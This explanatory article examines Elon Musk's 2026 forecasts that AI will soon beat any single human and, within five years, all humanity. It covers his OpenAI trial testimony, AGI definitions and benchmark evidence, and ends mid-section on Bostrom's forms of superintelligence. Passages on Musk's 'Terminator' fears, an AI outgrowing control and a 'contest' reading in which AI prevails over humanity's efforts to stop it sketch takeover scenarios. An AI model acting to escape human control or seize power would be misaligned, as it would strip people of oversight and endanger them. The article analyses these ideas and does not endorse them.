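# Elon Musk's 2026 forecast that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humanity within five years

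## What Musk told the court in April 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, forecast several times in 2026 that artificial intelligence would soon be smarter than any single human being (the single-person threshold) and, within about five years, smarter than all human beings combined (the all-humanity threshold). The second claim is much larger than the first.

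Musk testified under oath in April 2026, when his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI came to trial. Press reports of his testimony include his claim that AI will surpass the intelligence of any single person. His forecast about all of humanity has also become associated with that testimony, but it comes from other statements he made that year.

### The lawsuit

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity. He was its main early donor, contributing $38 million by his own account. He left the board in 2018. According to Local News Matters, he explained on the stand that Tesla was then so close to bankruptcy that he was sleeping at the factory. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, instead describes a power struggle with Altman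 over who would be chief executive.

A year after his exit, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in it. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his control.

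The trial took place in the federal courthouse in Oakland, California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. Musk was the first witness and testified on 28, 29 and 30 April. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) puts his total time at more than seven hours. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that on 18 May the jurors needed less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the case was decided on a time limit, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the future of AI.

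### The testimony

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, examined him on 28 April. After about half an hour on his life and companies, Molo asked for his views on AI. Musk made the forecast while explaining the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI about as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* quotes him as telling the jury that AGI is the stage at which AI becomes "as smart as any human", and that "we are getting close to that point".

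The fullest version of what followed comes from a local television reporter, Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, who quotes Musk as saying, "My guess is AI will probably be smarter than any human... next year." The ellipsis is Wang's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) has a shorter form, in which Musk expects AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as next year, with only the first phrase in quotation marks. The difference matters a little, because "as soon as next year" gives only the earliest date, while the fuller wording gives a likely one. Wang's entry uses both forms, apparently as equivalents. In the fuller wording, Musk also calls his forecast a guess, a word the shorter reports leave out.

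Press quotations from the court may not be word for word. Later the same week, the judge said it was ironic that Musk was building the very thing he feared, and three outlets reported her words differently. In SecurityWeek she says that he is creating a company "in the exact same space", in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* the company is "in the exact space", and in Piedmont Exedra he "is developing the same technology". The meaning is the same in all three, and quotations from Musk are presumably inexact to a similar degree.

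Musk also told the jury that he had tried to warn President Obama about AI, at a meeting that Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) dates to 2015, but that at the time "AI was not good enough to seem scary smart". He then said, "Here we are in 2026, AI is very smart." In Wang's report, "scary smart" describes what AI had not yet become when Musk met Obama, though out of context it sounds like a description of present systems, for which he used the milder "very smart".

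Musk also spoke that day about what would follow if the forecast is right. He said he had long worried about what happens when computers become much smarter than people, and he compared the situation to having a "very smart child". When the child grows up "you can't control that child", he said, but you can instil values such as honesty and integrity. The comparison assumes that people lose control of AI once it is sufficiently smarter than they are, and that values instilled early will last as it develops. Neither assumption is obvious, and the reports record no argument for them. He warned that AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026), and contrasted a future like the film *Terminator* with one like *Star Trek*. The same article quotes him as saying that the day when AI could surpass human intelligence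 "is approaching fast", but that remark does not include a date.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination on 29 April. He asked whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. Musk said that it does, and agreed that xAI has the same risk. According to Axios, Savitt argued that Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AGI as the people at OpenAI did. A jury could believe Musk's forecast and still find for OpenAI, so Savitt had no reason to challenge it. The accounts of the cross-examination contain no question about what Musk meant by "smarter" or about his evidence for the date.

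On 30 April, Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had Musk acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", Piedmont Exedra reported. Cohen wanted the admission to hold Musk to a 2020 Twitter post that called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft", but it is also a reason to take "smarter than any human" literally.

### Why the judge limited talk of AI's dangers

Gonzalez Rogers wanted little discussion of this in her courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers, and said the court would not get "sidetracked". The claims before the jury were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Whether AI may one day kill people has no bearing on whether Musk attached conditions to his donations or sued in time.

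The sharpest dispute was over Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk's side and a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a widely used AI textbook. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his evidence as unreliable. She mostly refused, but barred him from giving his opinion on the likelihood of a catastrophe or human extinction. Piedmont Exedra reports that on 30 April, with the jury out of the room, Molo argued that the ruling covered only numerical estimates. He had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. The judge answered that Russell could not discuss the matter at all, and when Molo insisted that the risk was real, she replied, "I believe that you believe that."

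The subject came up anyway, because OpenAI's founding purpose was safe AGI, and nobody could explain the charity to a jury without saying what AGI is and why its founders feared it. Musk cited the same fear when he explained his motives. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's. Under the financial terms as Musk remembered them, the for-profit arm was to have a limit on profits and would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". If that recollection is right, his prediction that AGI is a year away implies that the for-profit arm should cease to exist in about a year.

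SecurityWeek describes Musk as having skirted the judge's guidance when he defined AGI and gave his date, but Piedmont Exedra places her warning about getting sidetracked on 30 April, two days after the forecast. Either she gave the warning more than once or Musk made the forecast before she gave it. Their clearest clash came at the end of his testimony. Musk said that anyone making a lot of robots had to avoid "a Terminator situation", and when his lawyer asked what the worst case was, he answered "that AI kills everyone". The judge said "They got it, that's enough," according to The A.V. Club, and KTVU reported that she told him to make no more such statements.

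Her limits applied to talk of danger and did not stop Musk from saying when AI would become smarter than a person. Nothing in the reports suggests that she cut off a longer forecast.

### Where the five-year claim comes from

The Philadelphia Inquirer, Wang, SecurityWeek and the Washington Examiner all covered what Musk told the jury about AI's abilities. None of them reports him saying that AI will surpass all of humanity within five years, or that it already outperforms most people. The closest he comes to the second claim is saying that AI in 2026 "is very smart".

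The five-year claim is documented outside the trial. Musk made it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, on his social network X in June, and in an interview with *The Economist* in July. The Hungarian daily Népszava summarised the interview in *Elon Musk*. Air Mail's *the view from here*, published before the verdict, discusses the lawsuit and SpaceX's plans to sell shares to the public. It cites the five-year figure Musk gave at Davos for his view of where AI was heading, although the trial was in the news at the time.

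Newspaper accounts of seven hours of testimony omit a great deal, so even though they agree, they cannot prove that Musk never made the larger claim in court. The official transcript could settle that. Some accounts, including those in Axios and the Washington Examiner, omit even the prediction for next year. But The Philadelphia Inquirer, Wang and SecurityWeek all report it, and it would be odd if all three had left out a larger one about the whole of humanity. It is therefore sensible to attribute the one-year claim to the testimony and the five-year claim to Davos, X and *The Economist*.

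Musk's oath required him to report his belief honestly, but it does not make the forecast more than the guess he presented it as. He also had an interest in the answer, because his case as plaintiff rested on the importance of AGI and he owned a company trying to build it.

### The terms and the dates

Musk defined AGI as AI "as smart as any human", a demanding standard if "any" includes the most able person in each field. Others use the term more loosely. SecurityWeek describes it as advanced AI that "surpasses humans at many tasks", a standard that machines met years ago if chess and Go count among the tasks. By Musk's definition, AI smarter than any single person is just beyond AGI. He did not separate the two on the stand, saying first that AGI was close and then that AI would probably be smarter than any human next year.

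Superintelligence is a stronger notion. It means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. On 13 May, Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that in 2018 the staff did not know whether they might set a system running one night and find it the next morning "so unbelievably smart that it can crack encryption and take over the world", or whether that was science fiction, according to KTVU. A system could cross the single-person threshold by a small margin without being superintelligent. A superintelligent system could beat every expert at that expert's own work and still fall short of what billions of people achieve together. The all-humanity threshold is therefore higher than the usual definition of superintelligence requires.

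In testable form, the forecast is that AI will be smarter than any single person as early as 2027 and smarter than all of humanity by about 2031. The first date comes from the April testimony, when "next year" meant any time in 2027. At Davos, three months earlier, Musk had said that it could happen by the end of 2026. The second date comes from adding five years to the dates of his other statements, which gives January 2031 counting from Davos and July 2031 counting from the interview with *The Economist*. Read strictly, "as early as" would allow 2027 to end without a machine smarter than any human and without Musk being wrong. But Wang recorded him as saying "probably", and on that wording he would have missed a date that he thought more likely than not.

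## What it means for AI to be smarter than most people, or than any person

Musk's date of 2027 depends on what "smarter than" means. The phrase can mean that AI beats the average person on most tasks, that it beats the best person in the world on some tasks, or that one AI system beats every person on every intellectual task.

### Three claims in one phrase

An AI can be smarter than most people on most tasks without matching an expert on any, because the average person has no training in most skills. Few people can prove a theorem, read a contract in Portuguese or repair a database. A system with modest ability in all three would outperform the average person at each, but still do worse than a mathematician, a Portuguese lawyer and a database engineer in their own fields.

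Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, show how little it can mean for AI to be smarter than most people. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the exam in 2020, online workers without specialist training got 34.5% right, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%. GPT-3, the best model that year, scored 43.9%, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. It beat the typical test-taker even though it usually failed to add two four-digit numbers. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the estimate for experts.

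Computers beat the best person at a single task even earlier. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

"Smarter than any human" is the strongest claim, since it requires one system to beat every person on every intellectual task. If a chemist still plans experiments better than the AI does, the AI has not surpassed that chemist. A defender of Musk could fairly reply that "smarter" is an overall judgement, since people would call Einstein smarter than a Princeton taxi driver who knew the streets better. The forecast should not fail because of such a narrow advantage. But an overall judgement needs a rule for combining abilities, and when abilities are very uneven, the choice of rule can determine who counts as smarter.

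### Why uneven ability makes the scoring matter

Human skills tend to be correlated. Someone who proves new theorems can nearly always follow a simple instruction and remember yesterday's meeting. AI skills are much less correlated, so a system can be far better than experts at one skill and worse than a novice at another.

Training explains part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The method works well where a computer can check the answer, as with code and proofs, but badly where only an experienced person can judge the work, perhaps months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in the month of Musk's testimony, fits this pattern. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and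 mathematics. The speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

The following invented scores, out of 100, show what unevenness does to a contest between an AI and three human specialists.

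| | Proving theorems | Programming | Forecasting | Editing a film | Running a long project | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Mathematician | 90 | 85 | 70 | 35 | 60 | 68 | 35 |
| Film editor | 10 | 30 | 40 | 95 | 60 | 47 | 10 |
| Manager | 50 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 58 | 50 |

The AI comes first on three of the five tasks, more than anyone else, and it beats each of the three people separately on a majority of tasks. The mathematician has the highest average score. The manager wins if contestants are ranked by their worst score, which is a sensible rule for a job where one failure ruins everything. The AI is not yet smarter than "any human", because that requires that no person beat it at any task, and the film editor and the manager each beat it at something.

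Averaging also assumes that one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no such scale. Suppose a harder mathematics test with no upper limit gives the AI 200 for theorems and leaves the other three contestants' scores unchanged. The order in mathematics stays the same, but the AI's average rises from 60 to 81 and it now wins on that rule too. Comparing worst scores also assumes that 50 in one subject equals 50 in another. Requiring the AI to win every task avoids the problem, because only the order on each task matters.

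### What AI could do in April and in December 2026

When Musk testified, the best-known measure of AI progress was a chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It shows each model's 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced and defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

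P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. An 80% chance requires (t/h)^β to be one quarter, so if β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of three hours or less.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had the longest horizon on the chart at the start of April, at about 12 hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had begun to solve METR's hardest tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end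 of the year. By March she expected it to exceed 100 hours.

The next large update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at that pace.

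METR's estimate of the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

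The bigger limitation for Musk's claim is whom METR hires. Its professionals have about five years' experience on average and come to each task without knowing the project. The horizon therefore compares AI with competent people who are new to the project, and no horizon, however long, will show that AI beats the best programmer alive. It may also slightly understate AI's ability, since people fail some of the tasks too. ErnestScribbler found that counting their failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%.

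AI has surpassed the best individual mathematicians. Late on 23 November, Anthropic published a proof by its Claude model of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture made by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to calculate certain formulas. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, both are long sums of products that differ only in the determinant's minus signs, which allow cancellations that make it quick to calculate. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of steps eventually outgrows every polynomial in the number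 of rows.

Before November, the best proven lower bound for the permanent was on the order of m² log m steps, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). That is less than a polynomial such as m³, and nobody had improved on it in more than forty years. The new proofs raise the bound above every polynomial. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The paper also covers number systems in which plus and minus are the same, where the permanent equals the determinant and the proof has to use a different formula. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

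No person had managed this in 47 years, so it is a very clear case of AI beating the best human at a task. Unlike chess, which is a closed game, this was research that leading specialists had tried and failed to do.

Forecasting is a useful contrast because it deals with elections, wars and markets, where no program can check the reasoning. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Entrants give probabilities for real events and score points as the events are decided. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, shortly before the end, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds such bots,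 nonetheless compares the tournament to an exhibition match and does not think it proves that machines are equal to people. But he also notes that top human forecasters already use AI in their research, so the bots may have beaten people who had AI's help.

A more controlled comparison slightly favored humans. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, set ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from the same summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 a year earlier. In the individual ranking, however, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. That result is hard to attribute to chance alone, because the 274 bots had far more chances of a lucky first place. In forecasting, then, AI is level with a team of professionals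 and has probably not passed the best individuals.

These successes also belong to different systems. An unreleased research version of Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, a specialised forecasting bot won the cup, and the working-week result is for GPT-6 Astra. Musk's claim requires a single system that can do all of these things. Building one may be a small step, since the same general models can power many specialised tools, but nobody has demonstrated such a system.

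### Where people still do better

One intellectual task that one person does better than AI is enough to show that AI is not yet smarter than every human. The Remote Labor Index offers many such tasks. They are real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI passes if a client would find its work at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best AI passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best pass rate has risen steeply, but an ordinary freelancer still did better than Fable 5 on about 84% of projects. Newer models may narrow the gap.

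The newest models fell short in a smaller test of the same kind. Epoch AI gave six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Judgement is a weak point in METR's November results too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weakness is shrinking, but with so few such tasks there is little evidence of how fast. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on test design, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

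AI agents are less reliable when the work is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the ability of the company's agents as a "jagged frontier". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. Naam's figures may exaggerate the gap, because some real assignments are impossible as given. If more than a fifth were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any length.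 Even so, AI has to handle real assignments as they come, and impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if they were very common.

People also learn on the job. An employee who starts out knowing nothing about a company knows a great deal about it after six months, and long projects depend on that knowledge. METR warns that its tasks leave this knowledge out, because neither the people nor the models doing them start with any.

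Almost all of this evidence comes from work on a computer. Physical dexterity is not part of intelligence, so Musk's forecast can come true without better robots. But surgeons and field geologists also rely on intellectual judgement, which the tests above do not measure.

### Attempts to define AGI in a testable way

In the oldest test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person in a written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in 2025 in which judges held five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and a real person, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But the test measures how well a machine imitates a person, so a system that was plainly cleverer than any person would have to hide its ability to pass.

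OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to what people care about, but it leaves out thinking that nobody pays for, and "most" allows large exceptions. The charter also does not specify whether the humans are average workers or the best ones.

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring skills at all, since a developer can make a system skilled at any task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and made a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test it. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a version of the puzzles in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. The puzzles are all of one type, and most people, including Chollet, did not conclude from the result that o3 was generally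 intelligent.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most intellectual tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A system at the top level, which they call artificial superintelligence, outperforms everyone. This matches Musk's "smarter than any human", so his prediction for 2027 is several levels above what they would call AGI. Nobody can use the scale to rate a system without a list of tasks to test, which the proposal doesn't include.

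In 2025, Hendrycks, who also led the work on MMLU, and a large group of co-authors listed ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, gave each ten points, and defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult on all of them. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 out of 100, with zero for storing long-term memories. The total has the same problem as the average in the invented contest above, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Even a system with full marks would only match a well-educated adult, who is far below the best person in each field.

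One of the AGI questions on Metaculus avoids that problem by requiring a single system to pass several tests. It has to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, assemble a complicated model car, solve programming problems, and score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average. Because each subject has a minimum, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. But most of the tests are set at the level of a capable person, so a system could pass them all and still do worse than specialists.

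### What would settle the matter by the end of 2027

None of these definitions would decide Musk's forecast as it stands. A fair rule for judging it, fixed in advance, would combine DeepMind's top level with a list of tasks. Professional bodies in, say, fifty fields could each choose a few tasks they consider central, which would exclude trivia such as street names, and nominate their best people to do them. Those people would work without AI, because otherwise the test would compare AI with people using AI. A single AI system would do every task with the same materials and deadlines as the people, and judges would not know whose work they were reading.

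The rule would have to allow for chance, because an AI that is better than the best person at every one of 100 tasks could still lose some contests. If each contest has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the AI will win all 100 with a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A single defeat should therefore lead to a rematch on that task, and only repeated defeats should count against the AI.

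It would be much easier to show that AI has not crossed the single-person threshold than to show that it has. If ordinary freelancers still do better than the best AI on a good share of the Remote Labor Index at the end of 2027, or several professional forecasters still finish above every bot, then AI has not crossed it, and no large contest is needed to find out. Good results on those tests would not be enough to confirm Musk's claim, because AI could match a paid freelancer without beating the best one.

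Long projects are the hardest part to test. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the best people in a field charge far more and are seldom free for a month. Six-month projects would cost even more, and would have to start by mid-2027 to finish by the end of that year.

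## What it could mean for AI to be smarter than all humans combined

Judges can test whether AI is smarter than any single person by comparing it with the best person at each task. That test doesn't work for Musk's five-year forecast, which compares AI with some eight billion people combined, because no individual can represent all of them. Musk has not said how to combine their intelligence.

Musk's remarks suggest several ways to judge whether AI is smarter than all humans combined. In one interview he expected AI to exceed "the sum of all human intelligence", and said that human intelligence might eventually make up less than 1% of the total, as if intelligence were a quantity that could be added up. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he asked how long AI would take "to do what all humans can do combined". That December he wrote on X that AI would "superset"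 human intelligence, a term from mathematics, where a superset of a collection contains everything in it. He has also compared people living with AI to chimpanzees living with people, which is about who is in charge.

The forecast could therefore have at least four meanings:

1. Processing: the world's AI chips do more computation per second than all living human brains.
2. Output: in one year, AI produces more intellectual work, such as proofs, programs, designs and books, than all people do.
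3. Superset: AI can solve every problem that humanity can solve by working together.
4. Contest: if AI and humanity had conflicting aims, AI would get its way even if people did all they could to stop it.

### Testing the four meanings

Processing is the only one of these meanings that can be added up, because the operations that different chips do each second can be summed. But more processing does not always mean more intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, most of them in a region that coordinates movement. A data centre that generates advertisements all year counts for as much as an equally powerful one that looks for new drugs. If engineers run the same model on half the chips, the processing halves but the model's ability stays the same. AI could therefore pass humanity's total processing and still be unable to edit a film, or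 outperform every research institute in the world long before reaching that total. The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by several orders of magnitude.

Intellectual output seems more relevant, but machines overtook humanity in arithmetic long ago. A single Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, or about 125,000 for every person alive. Comparing AI's output with humanity's is only interesting if it covers many kinds of work, which would require a unit that can compare a proof with a novel.

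Counting finished pieces of work is an obvious but poor way to compare AI's intelligence with humanity's, as mathematics shows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. All 372 therefore cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failed attempts on some 3,600 other problems. At those prices, AI could soon publish more theorems per year than all mathematicians, if it does not already.

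The number of theorems is a poor measure of their worth, however. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems at will, for instance by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, and that the vast majority do not deserve attention. Even good theorems are hard to value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of them practical. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions to the preprint site arXiv have doubled in less than a year in some fields, but finds the value of AI's contributions difficult to quantify. Market prices would not solve the problem, because if AI made proofs almost free, the market value of its mathematics could fall while the amount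 of it rose.

The superset meaning does not require a unit of intelligence. AI crosses this threshold when it can solve every problem that humanity can solve. If people can solve even one problem that AI cannot, AI has not crossed it, however many others it solves. At present, each can solve problems that the other cannot. AI proved VP ≠ VNP, which no person had managed, while freelancers still did better than AI on most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

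Both sets need a time limit, since people might well have proved VP ≠ VNP with another century to work on it. They also need a rule about resources. Eradicating smallpox took a good vaccine, but also thousands of vaccinators who went from village to village and governments that let them in. An AI with a better plan could not have done it without vaccinators, so a fair comparison either gives AI the same staff and permissions or judges only the plan. And since humanity can pool the abilities of all its members, AI should be allowed to pool the abilities of all its systems. That makes this threshold easier in one respect than the single-person threshold, where one system has to do everything.

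Musk's chimpanzee comparison suggests that by "smarter" he means able to win a contest against humanity. In a 2018 interview with Axios, he said that once people were far more intelligent than other apes, they "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". In a later interview about whether people would still be in control in ten years, he said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people, and that AI would be further above people than people are above chimpanzees.

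A contest between AI and humanity would measure power, and intelligence is only one source of power. One unarmed person in a forest would probably lose a fight with a group of chimpanzees. People dominate other primates because they have language, tools that earlier generations invented, and the ability to cooperate in the millions. A virus can kill millions of people with no intelligence at all. An AI that already controlled the electrical grids and the weapons might defeat humanity even if it were worse than people at most intellectual work, while a much smarter AI that ran in three known buildings might lose to people who cut off the electricity.

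The superset meaning is closest to the ordinary sense of "smarter than all humans combined" because it concerns ability rather than quantity or power. It is also the strictest about intellectual work, since it allows no exceptions.

### Why intelligence does not add up

Suppose a million average students compete with one great mathematician. If the job is to mark a million exam papers, the students finish in the time the mathematician needs to mark one. The work divides into independent pieces, so the students' abilities add up almost perfectly.

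If the job is to prove a hard theorem, numbers help much less. Let p be the chance that one student finds a proof alone, and N the number of students. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of one million students has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about one in a million. A mathematician with a one-in-ten chance is 100,000 times more likely to succeed than all the students together. Even if one student found the proof, somebody would have to recognise it among a million attempts.

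The million students could also vote. Suppose each has a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average 510,000 vote for the right answer, with a standard deviation of 500, so the majority is practically certain to be right. If each has a 49% chance, the majority is practically certain to be wrong. Real students have read the same textbooks and make the same mistakes, so their votes carry much less information than a million independent votes would.

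A group can also do things that none of its members could do alone. No single person knows how to make an airliner from metal ore, but humanity makes hundreds every year. Each participant needs to know only a small part of the work and how it fits with the next. What a group can do depends on the task and on how its members organise themselves.

A 1999 chess game tested this on a large scale. Microsoft hosted the game online and opened it to anyone with an internet connection. Garry Kasparov, still world champion two years after losing to Deep Blue, played against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who together were called the World. Each side had a day per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players published recommendations, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked through the positions with strong amateurs and professionals on public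 forums, where Kasparov could also read their plans. The World surprised him with a new idea on its tenth move. He won in October, after four months and 62 moves, and said that he had never put so much effort into a game.

In Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World, a team of 50,000 players who voted on each move, the team played far better than its average member because most voters followed the few people who had done the analysis. That made the team nearly as good as Kasparov, the best player alive, but if chess ability added up, it would have beaten him easily. Today a chess program on a phone would beat both sides.

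Psychologists have looked for a general ability of groups, comparable to the general intelligence that IQ tests measure in individuals. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups did better when members took turns speaking and were good at reading other people's emotions.

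Later research disputed this. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants. They found the factor again, and the way a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' skill did. The dispute is about small groups working together for a few hours, so neither side's results can be scaled up to a civilisation. Even if Bates and Gupta are right, and groups do well because their members are clever on average, it does not follow that doubling a group's size would double its intelligence.

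### Two definitions of intelligence applied to humanity

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality, as human thinking is compared with a chimpanzee's.

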